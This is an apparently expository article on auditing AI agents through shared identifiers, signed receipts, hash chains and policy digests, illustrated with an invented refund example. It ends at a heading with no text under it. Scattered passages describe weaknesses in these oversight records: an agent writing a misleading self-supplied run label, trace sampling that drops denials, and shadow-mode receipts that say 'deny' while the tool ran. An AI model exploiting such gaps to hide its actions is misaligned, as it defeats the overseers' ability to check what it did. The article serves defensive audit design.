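# Traceability in AI Agent Systems: How Shared Identifiers Link Attempts, Policies, Calls and Results

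## The records an agent run leaves and why they need shared identifiers

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the steps that produced it. For an AI agent, that means starting from a payment, an email or a changed file and finding the action that caused it, the rule that permitted the action, and the model and settings in use at the time. Several programs usually record these facts, each in its own log, so tracing an outcome mostly means joining those records. Shared identifiers, values that appear unchanged in more than one record, make this possible.

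### Agents, tool calls and runs

An agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes an agent from a plain chatbot by the model's access to external tools and its ability to plan and execute a task on its own.

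A tool is a program that the model can request, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface. The model produces only output such as text. In a tool call, that output names a tool and gives its arguments, and ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. In an example from its *Tools* page (2026), a client calls `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the server returns a line of text about the weather and a flag that marks whether the call failed. The messages are in JSON, a text format built from named fields.

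Many deployments place an enforcement point, a component that allows or denies each call, between the agent and its tools. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to final state, including the work of any sub-agents. An attempt is one proposed action within a run, whether or not the enforcement point allows it. A retry is a new attempt.

Even a complete list of calls can fail to document a run if nothing links the calls to that run. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts agent logging by whether it captures whole executions, single invocations, or messages between agents and components. A logging method counts as execution-level only if it associates several events with the same execution, so isolated records of model and tool calls do not qualify, however many there are.

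### One refund and its records

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's support agent for a $180 refund. The agent proposes the refund, but the enforcement point denies the call under version 7 of the shop's refund policy, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100. The agent asks for approval, a supervisor grants it, and the agent proposes the same refund again. This time the enforcement point allows the call and the payment service pays the refund.

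An attempt record holds the proposed action, here the tool `issue_refund`, the order number and the amount. The run manifest lists the model, prompt, tools, policy and environment that the run used, with their versions and settings. A policy decision records whether the enforcement point allowed or denied an attempt, and under which policy version, meaning the exact rules in force at that moment. A receipt is a signed or otherwise authenticated record of one call, or of one decision about a call. The payment service's signed confirmation is a receipt, and a policy decision becomes one when the enforcement point signs it. An artifact is a file, dataset, output or other object that the run reads or produces, such as the confirmation letter to the customer. The supervisor's approval is an ordinary business record, but a reviewer needs it to understand the second policy decision. Once linked,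 these form an audit trail from which a reviewer can reconstruct the run.

These words do not have settled meanings in the literature. The run manifest in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) is close to the sense above. It contains a run identifier, the scenario version and random seed, the model, a digest of the prompt, the tool profile and the policies. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses "tool manifest" for the list of tools an agent may call, which does not record anything the agent did. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling business agents, an "evidence manifest" is a collection of statements that support a request for permission. Researchers also draw up manifests before an experiment starts, listing every attempt they expect. Here, "experiment manifest" means that list, and "manifest" alone always means the run manifest.

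The term "receipt" covers records that differ in who signs them and what they contain. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires a signed receipt for allowed, denied and deferred actions, recording the action, the identities behind it, the decision, the reason and the outcome. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), both the requesting agent and the enforcement service sign the receipt, which identifies the exact policy documents responsible for the result. Many receipt formats from 2026 are individual Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than adopted standards, so a "MUST" in one binds only those who choose to implement it.

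### Matching the records, without and with identifiers

Without shared identifiers, the refund leaves something like this in four separate systems:

| Time | System | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Agent log | `issue_refund`, $180 |
| 14:02:10 | Enforcement point | `issue_refund`, denied |
| 14:06:31 | Approval desk | Refund of $180 approved |
| 14:06:44 | Agent log | `issue_refund`, $180 |
| 14:06:44 | Enforcement point | `issue_refund`, allowed |
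| 14:06:45 | Payment service | $180 paid |

It is easy to guess what happened from the table because it holds only one refund. Suppose that three customers ask for $180 refunds in the same minute and the runs overlap. Leaving the denied attempts aside, there are three successful attempts and three payments. A reviewer with only the tool name, the amount and a rough time can pair them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, because the first attempt could match any of the three payments, the second either of the remaining two, and the third only the one left. For n indistinguishable attempts and n results the count is n!, which passes three million at n = 10. Retries increase the count further. If the reviewer also cannot tell which attempts the enforcement point denied, the three payments could belong to any three of six attempts, and there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible pairings. Precise timestamps reduce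 these counts, but only where the clocks agree and the calls do not overlap.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the same problem in production. Agents automated Know Your Customer checks, a lender's identity checks on applicants, for a consumer credit product and gave same-day automated answers in about four out of five cases. An internal audit found that the agents' tool calls were logged but could not be traced to the decisions they had informed. US consumer credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the decision, and a call log without a case number is of little use in identifying them. The fix was a case identifier shared across the events. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, but the failure did not depend on an attacker or a weak model.

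Content can sometimes serve as an identifier. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent may email documents outside a firm only if a person has already approved the recipient and the file. For one email, the logs of the authorization server, the agent and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and attachment digest. The gateway computed its digest from the file it delivered, so its log is an independent evidence path, meaning a second record of the same event made by a component that the first recorder does not control. For another email, the agent's log lacks both the correlation identifier and any reference to an approval, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao judges that email "undecidable", which is neither a pass nor a violation.

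Content would not rescue the refund. Both attempts have the same tool, order and amount, so no comparison of their arguments can separate them. They need identifiers that someone assigned:

| Record | Run | Attempt | Policy | Approval | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | run-41 | att-1 | | | `issue_refund`, order 5512, $180 |
| Policy decision | run-41 | att-1 | refund v7 | none | Denied, over $100 |
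| Approval | run-41 | att-1 | refund v7 | app-9 | Order 5512, up to $180 |
| Attempt | run-41 | att-2, retry of att-1 | | app-9 | `issue_refund`, order 5512, $180 |
| Policy decision | run-41 | att-2 | refund v7 | app-9 | Allowed |
| Receipt | run-41 | att-2 | | | $180 paid, digest of confirmation letter |

The run manifest also includes run-41, which links every row to one model version and one prompt. The payment is now linked only to att-2. There is no payment for att-1, and the recorded denial explains why. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, also uses recorded policy decisions to explain why a tool never ran, so an analyst doesn't have to infer the reason from missing logs.

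An auditor would notice an allowed attempt with no receipt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims this as a benefit of correlation identifiers, since the surviving records show which others ought to exist. This works only if a surviving record points to the missing one. If another process had issued a refund and written no record, the table would look exactly as it does now. A separate property, coverage, describes whether the retained records include every attempt that should have left one.

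Each system must also pass the identifiers to the next. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions at the protocol level, so each request is sent on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to relate one call to another must issue an explicit handle, such as a basket number, and the model must pass that handle back as an argument. Similarly, the payment service can put att-2 on the receipt only if the agent's software sent it with the call.

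### How links break

A display name often covers several versions of a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still have "Development" status, define separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as the sample values. If the log keeps only the requested name, two refund runs a month apart can look identical in their manifests even though different models produced them. Tool names can also be ambiguous. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool has a `name` for machines and an optional `title` for display, but even the name needs to be unique only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so a record of a call must also identify the server. According to the specification, the server's self-declared name is not reliable for this because it isn't guaranteed to be unique.

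Retries break links when the record of the second try overwrites the first. If the shop's agent log had kept one row per refund and updated it, the row would end as "allowed, paid", and the denial would point to an attempt that was no longer in the log. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a more serious case. A coding agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase, and its process crashes before recording that it did so. The scheduler still lists the work as unfinished and starts another process, which opens a second pull request for the same change. An "attempt" here is one execution by a worker process, which is broader than one proposed action. Jarmak gives separate identifiers to the work that should happen once, to each attempt at it, and to each external effect. A retry then gets a new attempt identifier under the same work.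 If the payment service received the effect identifier and could match it to an earlier request, a repeated request would not have to cause a second $180 refund.

Software layers differ in what they count as a retry. When a Model Context Protocol server needs more input to finish a call, the client resends the call, which must have a new request ID. A reviewer who treats request IDs as attempt identifiers would count two actions where the agent proposed one. One model call can also cause several network requests through retries and redirects. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that gives those requests a shared logical call ID and counts the call once. Recordings from before version 0.105 lack this shared ID, and their sealed manifests still contain a doubled count of model calls.

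Recording a policy's version as "latest" breaks the link between a decision and its rule. Suppose the shop raises its limit to $250 in version 8. A reviewer who follows "latest" from the old denial finds a rule that allows $180, so the denial looks like an error by the enforcement point. Guda and colleagues found a related fault in the bank deployment, where a superseded policy had stayed in the agents' document store and the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. A log entry reading "latest" would have hidden this fault, because it would have referred to the policy the staff intended the agents to use, not the one they retrieved. The entry has to give a fixed version or a digest of the policy text.

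### Digests, signatures and tamper-evident logs

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from some bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole video. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character gives a different digest. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore name an artifact, and two parties with the same file can compute the same name independently.

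That property makes digests good identifiers for fixed artifacts but poor ones for events, since the two refund attempts have identical arguments and hence identical digests. NovaFabric therefore assigns time-sortable identifiers to runs and events, and identifies fixed artifacts by their SHA-256 digests. In *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, even the scoring program is identified by a digest of its source code. Changing that code creates a new evaluator identity, while old results keep the identity of the evaluator that produced them.

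Digests depend on exact bytes, and JSON permits many byte sequences for the same data. These two lines describe one refund:

`{"order": "5512", "amount": 180.0}`

`{"amount":180,"order":"5512"}`

Their digests differ because of the spaces, the field order and the trailing zero. A canonical form fixes a single layout. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies one: no whitespace between elements, field names in sorted order at every level, one way of writing each number, and UTF-8 as the byte encoding. Under these rules, the first line becomes identical to the second. The scheme is an informational document, not an Internet standard, and two systems must still agree on some details before their digests can match. The number 180 and the text "180" remain different. So do two strings that look alike on screen but use different Unicode characters, because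 the scheme preserves text as it stands. Very large integers lose precision unless the sender writes them as text.

A signer creates a digital signature over a set of bytes using a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. AARM requires the signature to cover the canonical form of the whole receipt and requires public keys that a reviewer can use offline. A valid signature establishes the receipt's origin and integrity, but not that its content is true. If the payment service's software writes the wrong amount, the signature will still verify.

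In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the record before it. If someone edits the third record, the digest in the fourth no longer matches. An operator who controls the entire log can still edit the third record and recompute everything after it, so a reviewer needs a later digest that somebody else has kept. Zhao's test for a claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof therefore includes a checkpoint held by another party and a comparison with a record that the agent does not write.

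Checking one record in a long hash chain against a final digest means working through every record after it. A Merkle tree shortens this check. It hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example with seven records. To prove that the fourth record is in the tree, the log supplies one digest each for the third record, the first pair, and the last three records together. The verifier hashes the fourth record, hashes the result with each supplied digest in turn, and compares the final value with the root. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a proof for a tree of a million records needs about 20 digests.

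A second kind of proof shows that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. When the example grows from four records to seven, this proof needs only one digest, which covers the three new records. Together, the two proofs make it possible to build a transparency log, an append-only public log in which readers can verify that an entry is present and that nobody has altered earlier entries. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for website certificates but note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. They also acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different readers.

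### What a reviewer can compute again

Once the records are linked and intact, a reviewer may want to replay the run, which means re-executing all or part of it under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. How much a replay can establish depends on the step.

A reviewer can easily recompute the refund denial. The rule in version 7 takes an amount and an approval. The recorded amount is $180 and no approval existed at 14:02:10, so the rule will always return "denied". A reviewer can also recompute the results of a parser, which turns the model's text into a structured call, and of a scoring program that compares an output with a fixed answer. Each of these checks requires a record of every input. If the policy also capped total refunds per day, the reviewer would need the total at the time the enforcement point made its decision, because the total at the end of the day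 could give a different result.

Automated tests often do not belong with these, though they appear to. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2 percent of the automated builds, and about 68 percent of those rerun builds were flaky, meaning that their outcome could change without a change in the code. The 68 percent figure cannot be applied to the other 97 percent of builds, since developers tend to rerun the ones they already distrust. Still, it is reason enough for a record to link each test result to the version of the code, the version of the test and the environment.

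A reviewer cannot count on reproducing the output of a hosted model, because the provider controls the weights and the routing of requests and can change either without notice. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generation, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". Seyedkazemi Ardebili concludes that running a hosted model again is a new experiment, not a reproduction, and researchers have since measured how far repeated agent runs diverge. If a reviewer gives the shop's model the same conversation and it proposes $150, or asks the customer for a photograph first, the new output doesn't show whether the original record is accurate.

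The practical solution is to store the model's output when it is produced and treat it as an input afterwards. A reviewer can then parse the call again from the stored text, reapply policy version 7 and compare the resulting decision with the recorded one. If the two decisions differ, the cause is in the parser, the policy, the inputs or the record, not in the model's variability.

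## Identifiers from the agent's owner down to a single attempt

The refund needed only two assigned identifiers, one for the run and one for each attempt, because a single shop owned the agent and most of the logs. When one company's agent calls another's, the records must also show who is responsible for each side, and the companies must agree on which one creates the identifier they both store. Inside a single host, a reviewer needs finer detail, such as the state of the data and the rules in force when the agent proposed a particular call. Two designs from 2026 work at these two scales.

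### Identifiers for calls between organizations

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is a proposed protocol for requests between agents and services. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) defines how the protocol's identifiers relate to one another. It describes four layers, plus an Audit-ID that names the finished record. It is an individual Internet-Draft from May 2026, set to expire on 27 November 2026. The draft's "governance platform" is a service that registers agents and evaluates their requests.

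| Layer | Identifier | Who creates it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Agent-ID | Anyone can compute it from the agent's founding document | The agent's working life |
| Persistent | Owner-ID | The governance platform records it, under any scheme it recognizes | As long as the Agent-ID |
| Context | Session-ID (optional) | Left to other AGTP drafts | One session |
| Context | Task-ID (optional) | Left to other AGTP drafts | One task |
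| Per interaction | Request-ID | The calling agent | One request |
| Per interaction | Response-ID | The responding agent | One response |
| Per interaction | Action-ID | The agent that acts | One action |
| Governance | Evaluation-ID | The governance platform, when it starts an evaluation | One evaluation |
| Governance | Decision-ID | The governance platform, when it reaches a verdict | One verdict |
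| Record | Audit-ID | The responding agent, by hashing its signed record | One record, permanently |

The Agent-ID is the SHA-256 digest of the Agent Genesis, a signed document that registers the agent and names its owner. A change of owner requires a new Genesis, which produces a new Agent-ID. If the shopkeeper sells the business, the support agent's identifier changes even if its model, prompt and tools do not. An unchanged Agent-ID does not show that the model or prompt stayed the same. Hood's list of audit record fields includes neither, so a reviewer still needs the run manifest to check them. A separate field can name the person for whom the agent made a particular request, who is often not the owner.

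Of these identifiers, the Task-ID is the closest to a run identifier. It groups requests that belong to one piece of work, possibly across several agents. It is independent of the Session-ID, because a session can contain several tasks and a task can span several sessions. Both identifiers are optional, so records can comply with the draft without containing anything that marks where a run begins and ends.

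The Request-ID comes closest to an attempt identifier. A purchase and a lookup are both attempts in the sense used here, but an Action-ID is mandatory only for methods that change something, so an agent may omit it for a lookup. Hood requires the caller to create the Request-ID. This is useful when the connection fails and no response arrives, because the caller still has the identifier in its own log and can use it to ask the other side what happened. Hood's stated reason is that a caller with a server-made identifier could not prove it issued the request before the server received it. This argument is weak, because a caller can also write any time it likes into an identifier it creates itself.

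Evaluations and decisions have separate identifiers because one evaluation can lead to more than one decision. For example, a platform might defer a large refund and approve it an hour later, creating two Decision-IDs under one Evaluation-ID. The decision record holds the verdict and the reasoning. The evaluation record holds the inputs and must include a `contract_id` for the policy in effect. The draft leaves the format of that value to each operator and lists its specification as an open item, so an operator could write "latest" and still comply.

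### How the Audit-ID binds the layers

With each response, the responding agent creates a record containing the applicable identifiers, a timestamp, the response status and a digest of the request. It signs the record and then computes the Audit-ID as the SHA-256 digest of the complete signed text. The agent's next record includes that Audit-ID as `previous_audit_id`, so the agent's records form a hash chain. If an action depended on another agent's work, the record must also list that agent's ID and the Audit-ID of the earlier action, so a reviewer can move from one company's chain into another's. An agent that has no signing key yet may produce unsigned records, which join the chain in the same way, but verifiers must treat them as unverified.

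The Audit-ID protects the Evaluation-ID and Decision-ID but not the documents they identify, because the agent's record includes only the identifiers. The governance platform stores those documents and holds the key that signs them, so it could replace an evaluation with a newly signed version under the same identifier, and the Audit-ID would still match. Adding a digest of the evaluation to the agent's record would expose the replacement.

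It would also make personal data harder to delete. Hood suggests that a platform could answer a legal request for erasure by blanking the personal fields in audit entries, "preserving the chain". This does not work for the agent's own records as the draft constructs them, because blanking a field changes the bytes and the record no longer matches its Audit-ID. It works for evaluations because the chain contains no digest of them. A designer who wants records to stay verifiable and personal data to be deletable can keep that data out of the hashed record and refer to it by an identifier with no meaning of its own.

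AGTP records accompany responses. If the agent's own host blocks a call before sending it, no other party receives the request and no response can carry a record, so the host has to document the attempt itself.

### Attempts, state and rules inside one host

*PACE* (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement point that runs in the agent's host and checks each tool call just before it executes. The paper is mainly about security, but its record design also applies to ordinary audits.

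When the model proposes a call, the host saves an immutable record of it under a new attempt identifier. The record stores each argument either as a value or as a reference to a fixed version of a resource, and every later check reads this record. If the agent proposes to email a file and someone then edits the file, the record still identifies the version that the enforcement point examined. The host refuses any call that uses a resource it can neither copy nor link to a fixed version.

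Two counters record which state and policy applied to each decision. The execution version advances when the recorded state changes, for example when a completed call returns new data. The policy epoch advances when someone changes the rules, the tool schemas, the granted permissions or the code that connects the tools.

Li and colleagues give an example in which checking the policy epoch alone would miss a problem. The enforcement point has approved a call that will send a shared file over the network, because the file is harmless. Before the call goes out, a second call writes protected data into the same file. The policy epoch stays the same because the rules have not changed, but the second call advances the execution version. Just before the first call goes out, the enforcement point compares both counters with their earlier values, finds that the execution version has changed and stops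 the call.

A policy epoch covers more than a policy version. If the refund shop stored its supervisor's approval as a granted permission, the approval would advance the epoch between the two attempts, even though version 7 of the refund policy remained in force. The epoch is also just a count, so epoch 12 on one host is unrelated to epoch 12 on another. A reviewer can find the rules behind the number only if the host has kept a copy of them. The manifest that Li and colleagues describe therefore also includes a digest of the policy configuration, which a reviewer can check against the configuration itself.

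The host appends every proposal, outcome, refusal, cancellation and uncertain dispatch (a call it sent without seeing a result) to the record and never rewrites an earlier entry. A refused refund therefore stays in the record even after a later attempt succeeds. Blocked and cancelled proposals do not advance the execution version, because they add nothing to the recorded data flows. Two attempts can thus have the same execution version and policy epoch, in which case only their attempt identifiers distinguish them.

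For systems spread over several machines, an appendix to the paper adds an idempotency key, which stays the same across retries and serves the same purpose as Jarmak's effect identifier. The host never reuses an attempt identifier, and it must save a dispatch record to durable storage before it sends a call. If the dispatch record is missing after a crash, the call never left the host. If there is a dispatch record but no outcome, the call may have taken effect, and someone has to check before trying again. Li and colleagues specified this extended protocol but did not include it in the software they tested.

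In the same appendix, a message authentication code protects each entry. This is a keyed digest that can only be checked with the secret key used to create it, so anyone who can verify the log can also forge entries. That is tolerable within one organization. AGTP uses public-key signatures, which suit its setting better because a customer or supplier can verify a record without being able to create one.

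### When a PACE replay succeeds

A PACE replay starts from a run's initial state and feeds in the stored sequence of proposals and tool results. The replay software repeats the enforcement point's decisions and checks each state version, policy action, verifier decision and receipt from the component that executed the call. The replay succeeds only if every deterministic field matches the record, so a single different verdict makes it fail even if the run ends in the same final state.

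This process uses the model's stored outputs as inputs, as in the replay of the refund denial. A separate mode, which Li and colleagues call live replay, sends new requests to the model instead, and they report its results as a non-deterministic replication. When an ordinary replay fails, the manifest helps narrow down the cause because it records the code revision, the model revision, the random seed, and digests of the software container and the policy configuration.

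Some of the available records would support a more detailed replay than others. In the test of the complete system on a fixed set of 1,167 cases, the enforcement point made 32,867 decisions across eight benchmarks. Records with the full supporting evidence exist for 26,272 of them, about 80 percent. The other decisions come from two benchmarks for which the researchers kept only compact records. The paper gives the criterion for a successful replay but does not report how many stored runs met it.

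Even a perfect match shows only that the enforcement point applied its rules consistently to the stored inputs. The verifier uses the same labels, tool registry and graph-building code as the component that made the original decision, so both will miss any data flow that the code doesn't capture. Confirming that a tool really returned the recorded result would require an independent evidence path.

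### Why traces are not a complete audit trail

Software services can already pass identifiers to each other using Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. A trace covers one request and the work it sets off in other services. It consists of spans, each recording one operation with its start and end times. The standard defines a `traceparent` header with a 16-byte trace ID, an 8-byte ID for the caller's current span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace. Each service passes on the trace ID and replaces the span ID with its own, so software can reconstruct the tree of calls afterwards.

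A trace ID resembles a short-lived Task-ID, but the header has no fields for an owner, an agent or a policy. The standard also allows a service at the edge of a secure network to discard the incoming trace ID and start a new trace, so the link can end where one organization's systems meet another's. AGTP is stricter at that boundary, but it only says that a responder "SHOULD" return the caller's Request-ID. Software that relies on the chain should treat a missing Request-ID as a break.

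OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add some of the missing detail to each span, with attributes for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the individual model response. The attributes they list for invoking an agent don't include a policy version or a decision to allow or deny a call. PACE would record both but has no equivalent of AGTP's Owner-ID, so a company might reasonably use identifiers from all three together.

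Shared attribute names matter because private ones tend to diverge. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, by a developer of the Drupal web publishing system, describes AI spans that carried their grouping information in undocumented prefixes. Every dashboard and debugging tool had to parse the prefixes and rebuild the groups. A later change added a prefix that none of the existing tools could read. The proposed fix was to use OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier instead.

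The OpenTelemetry names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a query over logs from before and after the change has to look for both names. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes that repository as still in development. An organization that keeps traces for years should store the convention version with each trace.

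Operators commonly keep only a sample of their traces, because storing all of them is expensive and a sample is enough to measure speed and error rates. But sampling causes serious problems for an audit. Suppose the refund shop keeps 10 percent of its traces, choosing each one independently. The denied refund and the paid one were more than four minutes apart, with a supervisor's decision in between, so they could easily belong to separate traces. If they do, the chance that both survive is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. In the remaining 18 percent of cases only one survives, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude from an accurate record that the refund was never paid or that it was never denied.

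Many systems make the sampling decision when a span begins, which is too early for the shop to pick out the traces that contain a denial. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available at that point: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The policy decision is not among them because the enforcement point has not made it yet. Some systems wait until the trace is finished and can then select the traces with denials. They still discard other traces, so a reviewer who finds no trace of a call cannot tell whether the call never happened or the sampler dropped its trace.

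Keeping every trace would solve only part of the problem. OpenTelemetry makes system instructions and chat history opt-in, so spans recorded with default settings lack inputs that a replay needs. Trace Context also provides no signatures, so an auditor cannot tell from the spans alone whether whoever runs the log has edited them. Traces are still useful for diagnosis, and an audit record can include the trace ID as an extra link, as long as the audit does not depend on the trace still existing.

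### Identifiers that two evaluators compute separately

Most of the identifiers above are assigned: one program chooses a value, and the others must receive it and copy it. AGTP's Agent-ID and Audit-ID are computed, so anyone with the underlying document can derive them independently. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, applies the second approach to individual actions. This is another individual Internet-Draft, known as the Acta draft, and it defines an optional receipt field called `action_ref`:

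`action_ref = SHA-256(canonicalize({agentId, actionType, scopeRequired, timestamp}))`

The four inputs are the agent, the type of action, the permissions the action requires and a time, all written in the canonical JSON form described earlier. Farley wants two policy evaluators, perhaps run by different companies, to be able to judge the same action separately and arrive at the same reference. A reviewer can then match their receipts even though neither evaluator trusts the other.

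This works only if both evaluators use the same timestamp. If each reads its own clock, a difference of one millisecond gives two unrelated digests. Writing the same moment as `14:02:10Z` and as `14:02:10.000Z` also gives two digests, because canonicalization leaves text unchanged. Some program therefore has to choose the timestamp, fix its format and send it to both evaluators along with the call. That program could send an assigned attempt identifier in the same message. Unlike an assigned identifier, though, the computed reference would show whether the evaluators had received different agent names or sets of permissions, because their values would differ.

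The call's arguments are not among the inputs. Suppose that the shop's model proposes two refunds in one output, $180 for order 5512 and $40 for order 5513, and the software gives both the same timestamp. The agent, action type and permissions are also the same:

| | First refund | Second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent | support-agent |
| Action type | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
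| Permissions | `refunds:write` | `refunds:write` |
| Timestamp | 14:02:10.000Z | 14:02:10.000Z |
| Arguments (not hashed) | Order 5512, $180 | Order 5513, $40 |

The two refunds have identical `action_ref` values because SHA-256 received the same bytes both times. If the enforcement point denies the first refund and allows the second, a reviewer who joins the receipts on this field alone will find contradictory verdicts on what appears to be one action.

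Farley keeps raw arguments out of receipts for privacy but provides an optional `payload_digest`, which can hold a digest of the tool's input. If both evaluators include it, a reviewer can use it to tell the two refunds apart. The digest would not help if the model proposed the same refund twice in one output and the payment service paid both. Those two calls need separately assigned attempt identifiers, as in PACE.

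The same draft has an optional `iteration_id`, such as `run_7.sub_3`, for grouping receipts from one round of an agent's work. The agent supplies this value. The receipt's signature makes later changes detectable, but Farley states that it does not prove the value is accurate and that a malicious agent could set a misleading one. A programming error could have the same effect. If the refund agent labeled its denied attempt `run_6` and its successful one `run_7`, both signatures would verify, and a reviewer who searched for `run_7` would miss the denial. To prevent this, the host, rather than the agent, can create the run identifier and add it to every record, and `iteration_id` can be used only for sorting.

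## Reproducing a denial from a signed decision receipt

After matching a receipt to the right attempt, a reviewer may want to check that the decision follows from the policy. The Acta draft is a good test case because Farley specifies both the receipt and the policy digest in detail. Revision 03, from August 2026, is still an individual Internet-Draft and expires on 2 March 2027.

### A denied `delete_database` call

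The draft's example of an access decision receipt records a refused attempt to delete a database:

| Field | Value in the example | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type` | `protectmcp:decision` | Required | The kind of receipt |
| `tool_name` | `delete_database` | Required | The tool, under the name its server lists |
| `decision` | `deny` | Required | The result of the policy evaluation |
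| `reason` | `tier_insufficient` | Optional | A code for the reason |
| `agent_tier` | `signed-known` | Optional | How far the operator trusts the agent |
| `required_tier` | `privileged` | Optional | The lowest tier that may use the tool |
| `policy_digest` | `sha256:a8f3...c91e` | Optional | The policy in effect |
| `session_id` | `ses_7f8a2b` | Optional | The session |
| `issued_at` | `2026-03-22T14:32:04.102Z` | Required | When the issuer created the receipt |
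| `issuer_id` | `sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b` | Required | Who issued and signed it |

A separate signature object holds the algorithm, a key identifier and the signature, which covers the canonical form of these fields. The verifier must get the public key from outside the receipt, since a forger could put their own key inside it.

The draft has four trust tiers: `unknown`, `signed-known`, `evidenced` and `privileged`. A signed-known agent has presented a signed identity document with a verifiable key. A privileged agent also has the operator's explicit grant of elevated access. The agent in the example had no such grant, so it was below the tier the tool required. A reviewer can repeat that comparison using only the receipt, but has to trust that the issuer stated both tiers correctly.

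If an issuer leaves out all five optional fields, the receipt shows that the issuer denied some agent's call to `delete_database` at about 14:32, but not the reason or the policy. Even the full example does not identify the agent, because decision receipts have no dedicated field for that, although the optional `action_ref` includes the agent's identifier among its hashed inputs.

Besides `allow` and `deny`, the decision can be `rate_limit` or `require_approval`. `require_approval` means the enforcement point held the call until a person could approve it. If the refund shop worked this way, the $180 refund could remain a single attempt, with a later receipt for the outcome.

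A "deny" receipt does not prove that the tool never ran. Farley warns that a decision receipt records only what the policy evaluation returned. In the reference implementation, protect-mcp, the wrapper for tool servers starts in a "shadow mode" that observes calls without blocking them until the operator adds the `--enforce` option, according to Glama's *protect-mcp*, a catalog page that reproduces the software's documentation. The decision receipt has no field for the mode, so a reviewer also needs the wrapper's configuration to tell whether blocking was on.

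### Computing the policy digest

Version 7 of the shop's refund policy might consist of two files written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. The issuer would compute `policy_digest` in five steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file's exact bytes.
2. List each file's name with its digest, sorted by name.
3. Put the list into a JSON object with the engine's name and the label `acta-policy-digest-v1`, which identifies this method.
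4. Write the object in canonical form.
5. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the result and put `sha256:` in front of it.

With invented and shortened file digests, step 4 gives:

`{"construction":"acta-policy-digest-v1","engine":"cedar","files":[{"name":"approvals.cedar","sha256":"51c0…"},{"name":"refunds.cedar","sha256":"e7a2…"}]}`

The sorting in step 2 is necessary because canonical JSON sorts field names but leaves lists in their existing order. Without this sorting, two computers that read the same folder in different orders would compute different policy digests.

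Hashing each file separately distinguishes sets of files that could produce the same digest if they were joined and hashed once. For example, files containing `ab` and `c` join to make `abc`, as do files containing `a` and `bc`, so both sets produce the same digest, which begins with `ba7816bf`. When the files are hashed separately, the first file's digest begins with `fb8e20fc` in one set and `ca978112` in the other. Adding a separator between the joined files would not solve the problem, because a file can contain the separator too. With a vertical bar, files containing `a|b` and `c` become `a|b|c`, as do files containing `a` and `b|c`.

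The digest identifies the policy's text, not its meaning. Correcting a typo in a comment or renaming a file changes the digest even though the rules stay the same. Policies written as structured JSON settings are slightly less sensitive to textual changes, because the issuer puts them in canonical form before hashing them.

An issuer can also publish a policy bundle, a JSON file with the full text of every policy file, at an address that contains the digest. Anyone can then download the bundle, hash each file's text, rebuild the object from step 3 and compare the final digest with the one in the receipt. They don't need an account with the issuer or have to trust the download, since altered text would produce a different digest. The issuer can also send the bundle privately, which the refund shop might prefer because customers could learn from a public copy that refunds of up to $100 need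 no approval.

Older receipts may not allow this check. The change list in the IETF's copy of the draft shows that revision 03 introduced the common method. Before that, each implementation could choose its own. Versions of protect-mcp before 0.10.0 shortened the digest to 16 hexadecimal characters, and Farley advises verifiers to treat those values as opaque labels.

### Which policy was in force

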